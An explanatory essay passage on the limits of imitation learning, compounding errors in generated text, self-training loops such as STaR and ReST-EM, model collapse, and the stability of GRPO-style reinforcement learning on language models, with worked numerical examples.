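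It did grow in a third task, where a model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which must be more complex for longer sequences. Walking for 1,000 steps takes no more skill than walking for 100, but writing a 10,000-line program is harder than writing 100 programs of 100 lines. The theorem therefore removes one reason for longer tasks to be harder to learn, but a long task may still be harder because there is more to know.

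It also guarantees only that the learner comes close to matching the expert, who may perform poorly. If the expert wins 30% of its games, a perfect imitator wins 30% too.

### Mistaking actions for evidence

Foster and colleagues also assume that the expert's choices depend only on what the learner can see. This assumption often fails for text, because writers know things they don't write down.

Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a bacterial infection and half have a viral one. The doctor learns from a test which infection each patient has and prescribes antibiotics to 90% of the bacterial cases and 10% of the viral ones. The records contain only the prescriptions. A model trained on them correctly learns that a patient on antibiotics has a 90% chance of a bacterial infection.

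Now the model writes the prescriptions without a test result, so it prescribes antibiotics to half of the patients, whatever they have. But once "antibiotics" is in the transcript, the model gives a bacterial infection a probability of 90%, although the true figure is still 50%. It treats its own guess as evidence about the patient, and everything it writes next builds on that error.

Ortega and colleagues analyse this problem, which they call self-delusion, in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). Their solution is to treat an action as an intervention once the agent has taken it. Because the agent chose the prescription, the prescription is not evidence about the infection, and the agent can learn only from what follows, such as whether the patient recovers. A plain sequence model does not distinguish its own words from the world's responses, because both arrive as one stream of tokens. To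 teach a model this distinction, they propose training signals that show what an expert would have done in the learner's place, similar to the labels in DAgger.

Self-delusion can occur only when a hidden factor influences both the expert's actions and what happens later. In a board game where both players see everything, a model can safely condition on its own moves. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical tasks to be largely unaffected.

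### Doing better than the demonstrators

An imitator can beat its teachers if the teachers make different mistakes from one another. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict moves from chess transcripts, and it sometimes played better than every player in its training data. They prove that sampling at a low temperature can produce this effect.

Temperature controls how strongly a sampler favours the likeliest option. At a temperature of $\tau$, the sampler raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that in some position 60% of players find the best move, while the other 40% split evenly among four blunders. A model that imitates these players exactly plays the best move 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 90% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near 0. No individual player needs to be that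 reliable, because a low temperature favours the move that most of them choose.

The vote helps only when the best move is also the most popular. If 60% of the players fall into the same trap, a low temperature makes the model fall into it every time. Voting also can't find a move that hardly any of the players would consider, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search could.

Another way to outperform the average demonstrator is to record how well each attempt turned out and then ask the model for a good one. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on sequences that list the return-to-go (the total reward from that step to the end), the state, and the action for each step. The model learns to predict each action from everything before it. An attempt that earned a total reward of 5 becomes an example of how to act when the outcome will be 5. At test time, the user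 enters a high target, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives.

The Decision Transformer's training is entirely supervised and uses fixed data. Because the returns come directly from the recordings, the model needs no value bootstrapping and avoids the deadly triad. This helps when rewards come late. On one simulated hopping task, Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the end of each attempt. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which uses value bootstrapping, fell from 111 to 9 on a scale where an expert scores 100. The Decision Transformer still scored 107.

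Chen and colleagues also trained the Decision Transformer on 10,000 random attempts at Key-to-Door, a small grid game in which the player has to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty second room, and reach a door in the third. It succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for CQL. But random play succeeds in 3.1% of attempts, so the data should have contained about 300 successes. Behaviour cloning on the successful attempts alone reached 95.1%, so asking for a high return in this game did little more than select those attempts.

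*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) tested random data on harder tasks than Chen and colleagues did, using three simulated walking and running tasks. The Decision Transformer averaged 3.9 when trained on recordings of random behaviour and 100.8 when trained on a mixture of mediocre and expert recordings. Algorithms with value learning also scored only 7 to 10 on the random data, so the main problem was the data's coverage. Random players of Key-to-Door occasionally win, but random movements practically never make a simulated body walk, so the recordings contained no good attempts to select.

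Return conditioning may fail to combine parts of different recordings into a better route, even when the data contain every part. Suppose one recorded player goes from the start to a crossroads and then wanders off, earning 0. Another begins elsewhere, passes the same crossroads and finds treasure, earning 1. The best route from the start follows the first player to the crossroads and the second player from there to the treasure. Q-learning can find it, because it first learns that the crossroads can lead to treasure and then passes this value back to the start. A Decision Transformer trained on the same recordings has no example of what to do at the start when the target is 1, because every attempt from there earned 0.

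*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula that makes the problem clear. Write $\beta(a \mid s)$ for how often the recorded players took action $a$ in state $s$. In simplified notation, a model asked for return $R$ learns

$$\beta_R(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

The fraction gives more weight to actions that led to $R$ more often than average, so return conditioning only reweights what the recorded players did. In the example, no recorded attempt from the start earned a return of 1, so the fraction there is 0/0 and the data don't determine an answer.

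The formula also shows that return conditioning can favor a risky action over one with a higher average return. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. A model conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses the second action, since only that action ever gave 1, and gets 0.1 on average.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the failure to join parts of different recordings "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener et al., 2022) studies the conditions under which this kind of training succeeds.

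A network can partly overcome this limitation by generalising beyond the exact cases in its data. In the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues got higher scores than any in the recordings by asking the model for them. Emmons and colleagues tested a simple two-layer network on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and the recordings contain mostly pieces of the route. The network scored 25.6 when they conditioned it on a desired reward and 53.5 when they gave it the goal's location instead, slightly above the 50.6 published for CQL. They speculate that the spatial information helped it generalise. This method requires the user to know the goal's location in advance.

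### Do errors in generated text compound exponentially?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has made a more sweeping argument about compounding errors. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) summarises it, if each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, then a text of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

If a model has an independent 0.001 chance of making an error on each token, its chance of making no errors is 37% over 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 over 10,000 tokens. If nothing else affected the outcome, a language model would almost never complete a long task, however it was trained.

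The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, and that a single error ruins the result. Far more depends on some tokens than on others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites a measure by which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If only those tokens could go wrong, the success rate for 1,000 tokens would be 91% instead of 37%. In long algorithmic puzzles, errors also cluster on a few hard steps, according to *LEAD* (2026). A model that notices a mistake can also correct it, so the recovery constant in the DAgger bound matters too.

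Mistakes that stay in the context can also make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model of this effect. If each step would fail with probability $\bar q$ when no earlier step has failed, the failure probability at step $t$ becomes roughly $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $c$ measures the influence of past errors. With $\bar q = 0.001$ and $c = 0.05$, it is about 12.5% by step 100. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has fitted the formula to data.

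*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that language models often got the last digit of a product wrong when they wrote out the whole answer, but did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. The last digit should be easy to predict, because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the earlier digits of the answer are irrelevant to calculating it. One explanation the paper offers is that, after a wrong digit, the model continues as though the task called for wrong answers. This would resemble self-delusion, in that the model's own output changes its estimate of what kind of text it is in.

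*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a more controlled test of long execution. At each turn, a model had to look up numbers in a dictionary and add them to a running total. Models were nearly perfect at either step alone. Their errors came mainly from maintaining and updating the total over many turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though each operation was trivial.

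This fits the formula if $e$ falls as models improve. As with the lock, an error rate ten times lower allows a task about ten times as long. *LEAD* points out that errors still compound at the lower rate, but this sets a fixed limit on task length only if the error rate stops falling.

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) presents a theorem that there is a limit to how far any single unbroken chain of reasoning can go. The theorem assumes that each step shrinks the model's advantage over guessing by a constant factor, but the paper doesn't derive this assumption, and without it the advantage need not decay exponentially. Even if the assumption holds, splitting the task into short segments and starting fresh on each one keeps errors from accumulating.

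Measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest that the error rate has fallen a long way. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put it at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If a model had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, that chance would have fallen from about 18% to 0.3%. Errors may well have compounded at both rates, but the time horizon still grew about sixtyfold.

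METR's 2026 estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. But METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the longest ones can't show whether the trend is continuing.

The measurements also don't isolate the effect of imitation. Developers had trained all of these models with reinforcement learning as well as prediction, and in most of METR's tasks an agent can run its code, see that it fails, and fix it. The measurements are good evidence that generating text token by token doesn't prevent a model from completing long tasks, but we don't know how much of the increase a model trained only to imitate could have achieved.

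## Can training on its own filtered outputs improve a model repeatedly?

Imitation limits a model to the situations and solutions that somebody recorded. Developers can get past this limit and keep the supervised loss by using rejection sampling, in which they repeatedly sample attempts from the model and fine-tune it on the successful ones.

### Sample, filter, fine-tune

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this loop to teach a model to reason in writing. They had thousands of questions with known answers but almost no worked solutions. They started from GPT-J, a base model with six billion weights, and put about ten worked examples in its input. Each round then had three steps:

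1. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer for every training question.
2. A program keeps the solutions whose final answer is correct.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on these solutions with the next-token loss, and the resulting model starts the next round.

On a five-option multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its input and 68.8% after this training. Fine-tuning it to answer without reasoning reached only 60.0%. For questions the model got wrong, Zelikman and colleagues also showed it the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning with the hint removed. This raised the score to 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is 30 times larger.

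In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a similar loop, called ReST-EM, on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and kept at most ten correct ones per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data. The models learned more from their own solutions than from human-written ones, even when the researchers used one solution of each kind for the same set of about 5,000 problems. This may be because a model's own solutions are closer to what it would write anyway.

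STaR and ReST-EM derive from expert iteration, in which a search procedure improves on the policy's choices and the policy is then trained to imitate the result, as in AlphaZero. They replace the search with a filter. Because the filter discards failures, the remaining outputs are better on average than the policy's unfiltered outputs, so training on them can improve the policy.

### The same loss on different data

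Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that the model gives to a solution $y$, and let $r(y)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 otherwise. The model's success rate is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$$

Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights, and its gradient equals $\pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$. The gradient of the success rate is therefore

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

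The gradient of the expected reward can be estimated by sampling solutions, dropping the rejected ones, adding up the log-probability gradients of the rest, and dividing by the number sampled. So when the reward is 0 or 1, REINFORCE without a baseline is equivalent to next-token training on the successes, at least for a single step on freshly sampled solutions. Dividing by the number accepted instead changes only the size of the step.

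After the first step, the two procedures diverge. REINFORCE would draw new samples from the changed model, whereas STaR and ReST-EM take many steps on the same batch. Singh and colleagues justify this with expectation-maximisation, the "EM" in the method's name. If $\theta_0$ are the weights that produced the samples, then for any one problem

$$\log J(\theta) \ge \log J(\theta_0) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted } y}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y)\big]$$

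If fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of the accepted solutions to a problem by 0.2, the success rate on that problem grows by a factor of at least $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. This guarantee assumes the average is over all acceptable solutions, not just a small sample, and it covers only problems in the training set.

So STaR is supervised learning within each round and reinforcement learning over several rounds, with the same loss throughout.

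### One question with four answers

Suppose someone asks a model for a prime number between 20 and 30. There are two correct answers, 23 and 29. The model says 27 in 60% of attempts, 21 in 30% and 23 in 10%, and gives 29 a probability so small that no realistic number of samples would include it. The table shows what happens if developers filter the samples and fine-tune until the model reproduces what is left:

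| Answer | Correct? | Before | After filtering by truth | After filtering by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | no | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 21 | no | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 | yes | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 29 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a true verifier, about ten of every hundred samples pass, and all of them are 23. Training on them raises the model's accuracy from 10% to 100%. The model never outputs 29, which is equally correct, because 29 was never in the training data.

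Reinforcement learning wouldn't find 29 either. If the model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, the policy gradient changes each score in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - J)$. That gives −0.06 for 27, −0.03 for 21, +0.09 for 23, and 0 for 29.

Now suppose there is no answer key, and the developers keep whichever answer the model gives most often. That answer is 27, which is wrong. Before training, the model was right one time in ten, but training only on 27 teaches it to give that wrong answer every time.

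A second round changes nothing in either case, since every new sample passes the filter. On a single problem, filtering can only choose among answers the model already gives, so one thorough round provides all the benefit. Further rounds can help only if learning from one problem makes the model better at another.

### Generalisation between problems

Such transfer is possible because a network uses the same weights for every problem. The clearest example is Zelikman and colleagues' experiments with addition. GPT-J initially got less than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. Without hints, the model generally stayed poor at sums of one length until it became good at sums one digit shorter. After practicing on the shorter sums, it could occasionally solve longer ones, and those solutions became training data for the next round. After 16 rounds, STaR's overall accuracy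 on sums of up to five digits was 89.5%.

Singh and colleagues tested whether repeating the loop beats collecting more data in a single round. One round with three times as many samples per problem brought PaLM 2 to 40.3% on the mathematics test, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. This is only weak evidence for repeating the loop, because the differences are small and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat their runs and measure the noise. They also found that pass@k on test problems rose for every $k$ they tried, although the increase was usually largest at $k = 1$. This counts as expansion under the definitions used here, at least up to those values of $k$.

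However, transfer can stop while most problems are still unsolved. On grade-school word problems, GPT-J improved from 3.1% to only 10.1% after 36 rounds. Its final training set covered a quarter of the training problems, and it learned nothing from the rest because it had no correct solutions to them. GPT-2, an even weaker model, couldn't start improving on addition at all.

More rounds can also make a model worse. When Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2 on 2,342 programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second lowered the test score. Performance on the training problems kept rising, which is consistent with the bound above. The researchers suspect overfitting, since this set was about a third the size of the mathematics set.

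Checking the final answer also lets some bad reasoning through. A model that guesses among five options is right a fifth of the time, and the filter keeps whatever reasoning came before the guess. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at higher temperatures to find more correct solutions, but this made the trained models worse, and their written reasoning gradually became meaningless. Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and still got good results, perhaps because answers to competition problems are hard to guess. But when they tried STaR's hints, they got many more solutions that had correct answers but faulty reasoning.

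### Can the model be its own judge?

Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers have tried using the model's own judgement as the filter. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why this might work even though the model receives no new information about the world. It starts from the observation that language models are often better at recognising a good response than at producing one.

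In the simplest version of their theory, the model scores a response by the log-probability it gives to the whole text. Sampling rarely produces the highest-scoring response. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.95, it will write that exact response in only about 0.6% of attempts. But developers can draw several hundred samples, keep the one with the highest score, and fine-tune the model on it, which Huang and colleagues call sharpening. The model then tends to give that response at the first attempt, without needing hundreds of samples for every question.

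The number of samples needed depends on coverage, since a response with probability $p$ appears about once in every $1/p$ samples. Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on the best samples is essentially optimal when the starting model has enough coverage, and that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes work with less coverage. Neither method corrects the model's most likely answer if it is wrong, so sharpening leads to 27 on the prime-number question, as the majority vote did.

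Training on a model's most common answer works better when that answer is usually right, as it often is in mathematics. Before Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2, a majority vote over 64 of its samples scored 44.0% on the mathematics test. This was higher than its single-answer score after three rounds of ReST-EM, so the majority answers would have been reasonable training data. *The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model improved at mathematics by training on majority-vote answers to questions it had written itself, with no outside check.

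Written self-criticism has a similar weakness. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. If an error comes from missing knowledge, self-criticism cannot supply that knowledge. Test results or search results can, although the model may still misunderstand why a test failed.

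### Model collapse

Repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can be destructive. Suppose 1% of the texts a model generates mention some rare fact, and its successor trains on 100 of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the fact, and once it has disappeared, no later generation can recover it from the model's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that language models deteriorated in this way, losing rare content first, when each generation trained on text from the one before.

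In that experiment, synthetic text replaced the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) instead keeps the real data and adds each round's output to it. The paper proves that, for linear regression, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, reaching ten times the first round's error after ten rounds. If the data accumulate, each round adds less error (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, relative to the first), and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error.

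Keeping real data stops a model from getting worse, but it doesn't make the model better. STaR and ReST-EM improve the model by using the verifier, which adds outside information about which solutions are right. They also start every round from the original pretrained weights, a safeguard similar to keeping the real data. When Singh and colleagues continued from the previous round's weights instead, the model did about as well on the kind of programming problems it had trained on but clearly worse on a separate programming test.

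### Do the gains stop after two or three rounds?

An older claim on AI forums is that self-training always stops working after two or three rounds. The usual explanation is that a model trained to produce only its better outputs can no longer distinguish the best among them. ReST-EM fits this claim quite well, but STaR's 16 and 36 rounds seem to contradict it. However, the amount of training in a round varies. STaR's first round had only 40 training steps, and the number grew by 20% each round, so its first ten rounds may amount to one or two rounds of another method.

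*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared self-judging with a true verifier on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out from people's statements who always tells the truth and who always lies. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. The number of possible combinations grows from four with two people to 256 with eight. The models had already had instruction training, so the results don't show what a base model could do.

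For each puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and judged each of them 16 times. In the main setting, a solution counted as good if at least 60% of the judgements called it correct, and bad if at least 60% called it incorrect. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a good solution more likely relative to a bad one, so unlike STaR this loop also learns from failures. In another version, the model criticised and rewrote its solutions, and the training pairs consisted of a rejected draft and its accepted revision. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved after one round:

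| Model size (weights) | Before | Own judgements (best setting) | Own revisions | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The smallest model barely improved. Its 8.4% was the best result from four thresholds, and it got worse at the other three. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 31% in relative terms and improved at every threshold.

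To find the reason, Qi and colleagues had the models judge 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. The 4-billion-parameter model judged 55 of the 100 correctly and the 1-billion-parameter model 51. Both scores are close to guessing, but a small advantage is enough to learn from. If we pair accepted and rejected solutions from this sample at random, the larger model has accepted a correct solution and rejected an incorrect one in about 30% of pairs, and done the reverse in about 20%. For the smaller model, the figures are 26% and 24%, so the harmful pairs almost cancel out the helpful ones.

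After one round of training, the 4-billion model judged 72 of the 100 solutions correctly. This is evidence against the forum explanation, because training on its own preferred outputs had made the model a better judge. Yet its gains still shrank, with its score rising from 40.7% after one round to 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. The last figure is again the best of four thresholds, and the other three gave scores below 43.3%. The standard deviation is about two points, so the third round may have added nothing.

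The model could still learn more from the same puzzles, since using true labels for the second round raised the score to 53.2%. Self-judging also left pass@32 almost unchanged, at 78.0% before training and 78.8% after three rounds, which is consistent with sharpening.

Qi and colleagues put the usual gap between self-judging and a true verifier at 8 to 13 percentage points, but this compares the 4-billion-parameter model's self-judged runs with its best run on true labels, which had two rounds. After one round each, the gap is about six points. The 12-billion-parameter model nearly closed the gap by revising its own solutions, but only over one round, so we don't know whether it would have kept up over more rounds. On more open-ended mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter model gained much less, for example 1.6 points on a standard test.

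### Building harder answers from easier ones

A model that can't reliably judge its answers to hard problems may still be able to construct better ones. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, had models solve the parts of a problem, combined the results by a fixed rule, and used the combination as the training answer for the whole problem. For example, a model that can add short numbers finds that 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, and the rule joins these into 1133 + 2244 = 3377. The model then trains to solve the long sum directly, which lets it supply the parts of still longer sums.

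The researchers trained small transformers, with 14 million weights each, entirely by supervised learning. One began with sums of three to seven digits and progressed to 23 digits over eight rounds. Another began by navigating a single room and progressed to 13 connected rooms over twelve rounds. When the models instead labelled the harder problems by answering them directly, they made little or no progress on either task. So self-training can continue well beyond three rounds if the answers stay accurate as the problems get harder.

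Shin and colleagues give a simple bound on the errors. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the model gets at least one part wrong, and $\xi$ the chance that the rule gives a wrong result even when every part is right. The chance $\rho$ that the combined answer is wrong then satisfies

$$\rho \le \epsilon + \xi$$

Suppose a problem has four parts, the model gets each wrong 5% of the time, and the rule fails 5% of the time. Then at most 25% of the combined answers are wrong. If the model gets 60% of such problems wrong when answering directly, the combined answers are much better training data.

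Errors entered in both of these ways in the experiments. In the navigation task, a model that started with 79.9% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 19.4% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 99.4% reached 80.9%. In the addition task, the rule fails whenever a digit carries from one block to the next. For example, it combines 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 into 1160 + 2245 = 33105, but the right answer is 3405. With these errors in the data, performance improved at first and then fell. When the researchers filtered out such sums, performance improved again, and the model learned to carry between blocks, possibly because it had practised carrying within them.

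Training on accurate answers can also leave gaps in what a model learns. In a third task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The rule for producing training examples joined two strings and took the longer of their two longest runs, so it never produced a correct example of a run longer than both. The trained model did well overall, but its accuracy fell sharply on runs that crossed the join, and was close to zero when they were three symbols longer than the longest run in either part. The model generalised from carries it had seen to carries in new positions, but not to run lengths that were absent from the training answers.

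Larger models showed the same pattern on more practical tasks. Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with two billion weights, learned to write chains of two to four text-processing commands by joining its own single commands, and it also improved on chains of five and six. After three rounds, it solved 88% of test chains when it had practised combining all the commands involved, but 46% when it had seen each command only in isolation.

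All of these loops depended on researchers to supply the way to split each problem and the rule for combining the parts. For a new environment, someone or something would have to discover both first.

Shin and colleagues also used combined answers to prepare models for reinforcement learning. In one task, a small transformer had to apply five operations in a row to a string of letters. With reinforcement learning alone, the model never made a correct attempt, so it never received a reward. After brief fine-tuning on combined answers, only 77% of which were correct, the model succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it steadily.

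## Is reinforcement learning on a language model stable?

Once a model succeeds occasionally, reinforcement learning can replace filtering and fine-tuning. It also learns from the failures that rejection sampling discards, and it samples new attempts after every few updates, so each update quickly affects the data for the next. In games, this kind of feedback sometimes made training break down. Reinforcement learning on language models avoids the worst version of this problem by learning only from finished attempts, but this makes learning slow.

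### Sixteen attempts at one problem

Much of the RLVR on language models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give its formulas. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and an automatic check gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$. The training program then calculates the attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

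$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose only one of a group's 16 attempts is correct, and it earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.9375/0.242, or about 3.9, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. If eight attempts were correct, each success would have an advantage of 1 and each failure −1, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly than a common one.

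Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. To update the weights, the program compares each token's probability under the new weights with its probability under the old weights that generated it. Call this ratio $\rho$. The program maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

The clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, if a token starts with a probability of 0.10, the update stops raising it at 0.12 in the correct attempt and stops lowering it at 0.08 in a failed one. This lets the program take several steps on one batch without moving too far from the policy that produced the batch.

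If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, only $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or 1.6%, of groups contain a success and so contribute a gradient. Khatri and colleagues usually trained on batches of 48 problems with 16 attempts each. If every problem were this hard, 46% of these batches would contain no successes.

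Dropping the uninformative groups from the loss and retiring any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time each improved results in their experiments. But neither step helps with problems the model never solves.

### Learning without a critic

GRPO uses function approximation, and its data are often slightly off-policy, but it leaves out the third ingredient of the deadly triad, value bootstrapping. It has no critic and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The reward for a finished attempt doesn't change when the weights do, whereas in the two-state example, each update to the estimate also moved its target.

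The price is that the model learns very little from each attempt. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when success and failure are equally likely. In general, if the success rate is $p$, the average information per attempt is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the score for one attempt provides about 0.01 bits of information. A thousand attempts provide about 11 bits, not much more than it takes to identify which one succeeded. An attempt's length doesn't change this. In most of Khatri and colleagues' runs, an attempt could contain up to 14,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, and it still received a single score.

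Pretraining provides a signal at every token. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.25, that token carries two bits, and at that rate a 14,000-token text would carry 28,000 bits. Most of these bits concern wording and incidental facts, whereas the reward measures whether the model's own behaviour worked, so bits from the two sources aren't equally useful. Still, the amount of signal in pretraining helps explain why reinforcement learning does so much better when it starts from a model that already knows a lot.

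They may also explain why reinforcement learning can work with small changes to the weights. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the company Thinking Machines that, for reinforcement learning, training a small add-on to the weights works as well as training all of them.

On long tasks, a single score for the whole attempt is a very crude way to judge individual actions. If an agent makes one fatal mistake after hours of good work, GRPO makes the good actions less likely along with the mistake. A critic could in principle show where the chances of success dropped. It would also remove the need to run a group of attempts to get a baseline, which takes a lot of compute when each attempt lasts hours.

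Critics cause problems too, though. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO takes its clipping from, normally combines actual rewards with a critic's estimates. The usual method multiplies the influence of a later reward by $\lambda$ for every token in between. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the final reward's direct influence falls to 0.6% of its full strength for a token 100 places earlier, and to practically nothing for one 1,000 places earlier. The training signal for early tokens then comes almost entirely from the critic, and an inaccurate critic pushes them in the wrong direction.

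Khatri and colleagues describe VAPO, a 2025 method that uses a critic for long chains of reasoning and outperformed GRPO. VAPO trains the critic before the policy starts learning and adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the response. The first step comes from a paper that attributes PPO's collapse on long reasoning to how its critic learns values. So learned values can work on language models, but they need safeguards that GRPO doesn't.

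### Loss of entropy

GRPO learns from differences between attempts in a group, so the model must keep producing different attempts. Researchers measure this variety by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when it puts all of it on one. A model with zero entropy would write the same attempt 16 times and learn nothing from the group.

Without deliberate countermeasures, entropy drops sharply early in training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, observed this across many runs and found that a simple formula relates a model's score $R$ to its entropy $H$:

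$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between models. If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.6, the score rises from 44% to 49% as entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Using up the remaining entropy adds one more point, so the ceiling is 50%. According to *Entropy Collapse*, a set of reading notes on the paper, models used up 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their total gains in the first 200 steps.

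Suppose a model chooses one approach to a problem 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. Its entropy is 0.50. Rewarding the common approach until the model chooses it 90% of the time lowers entropy to 0.33, while rewarding the rare one until the model chooses it 30% of the time raises entropy to 0.61. Cui and colleagues prove more generally that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between how likely an action is and how much the update favours it. A pretrained model's more likely choices tend to be better, so the covariance stays mostly positive and entropy keeps falling.

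Clipping can also reduce entropy. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token with a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96 before clipping removes its gradient, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, even when the rewards are random. A common remedy, "clip-higher", is to raise the upper limit.

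Cui and colleagues proposed two others. Both restrict updates to the tokens with the highest covariance, Clip-Cov by clipping them and KL-Cov by penalising changes to their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide in the documentation of an open-source training library, gives these average scores on seven mathematics tests:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
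| With clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| With Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| With KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO did once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. The larger model gained more, but much of its gain came from two competition tests with so few problems that their scores are noisy.

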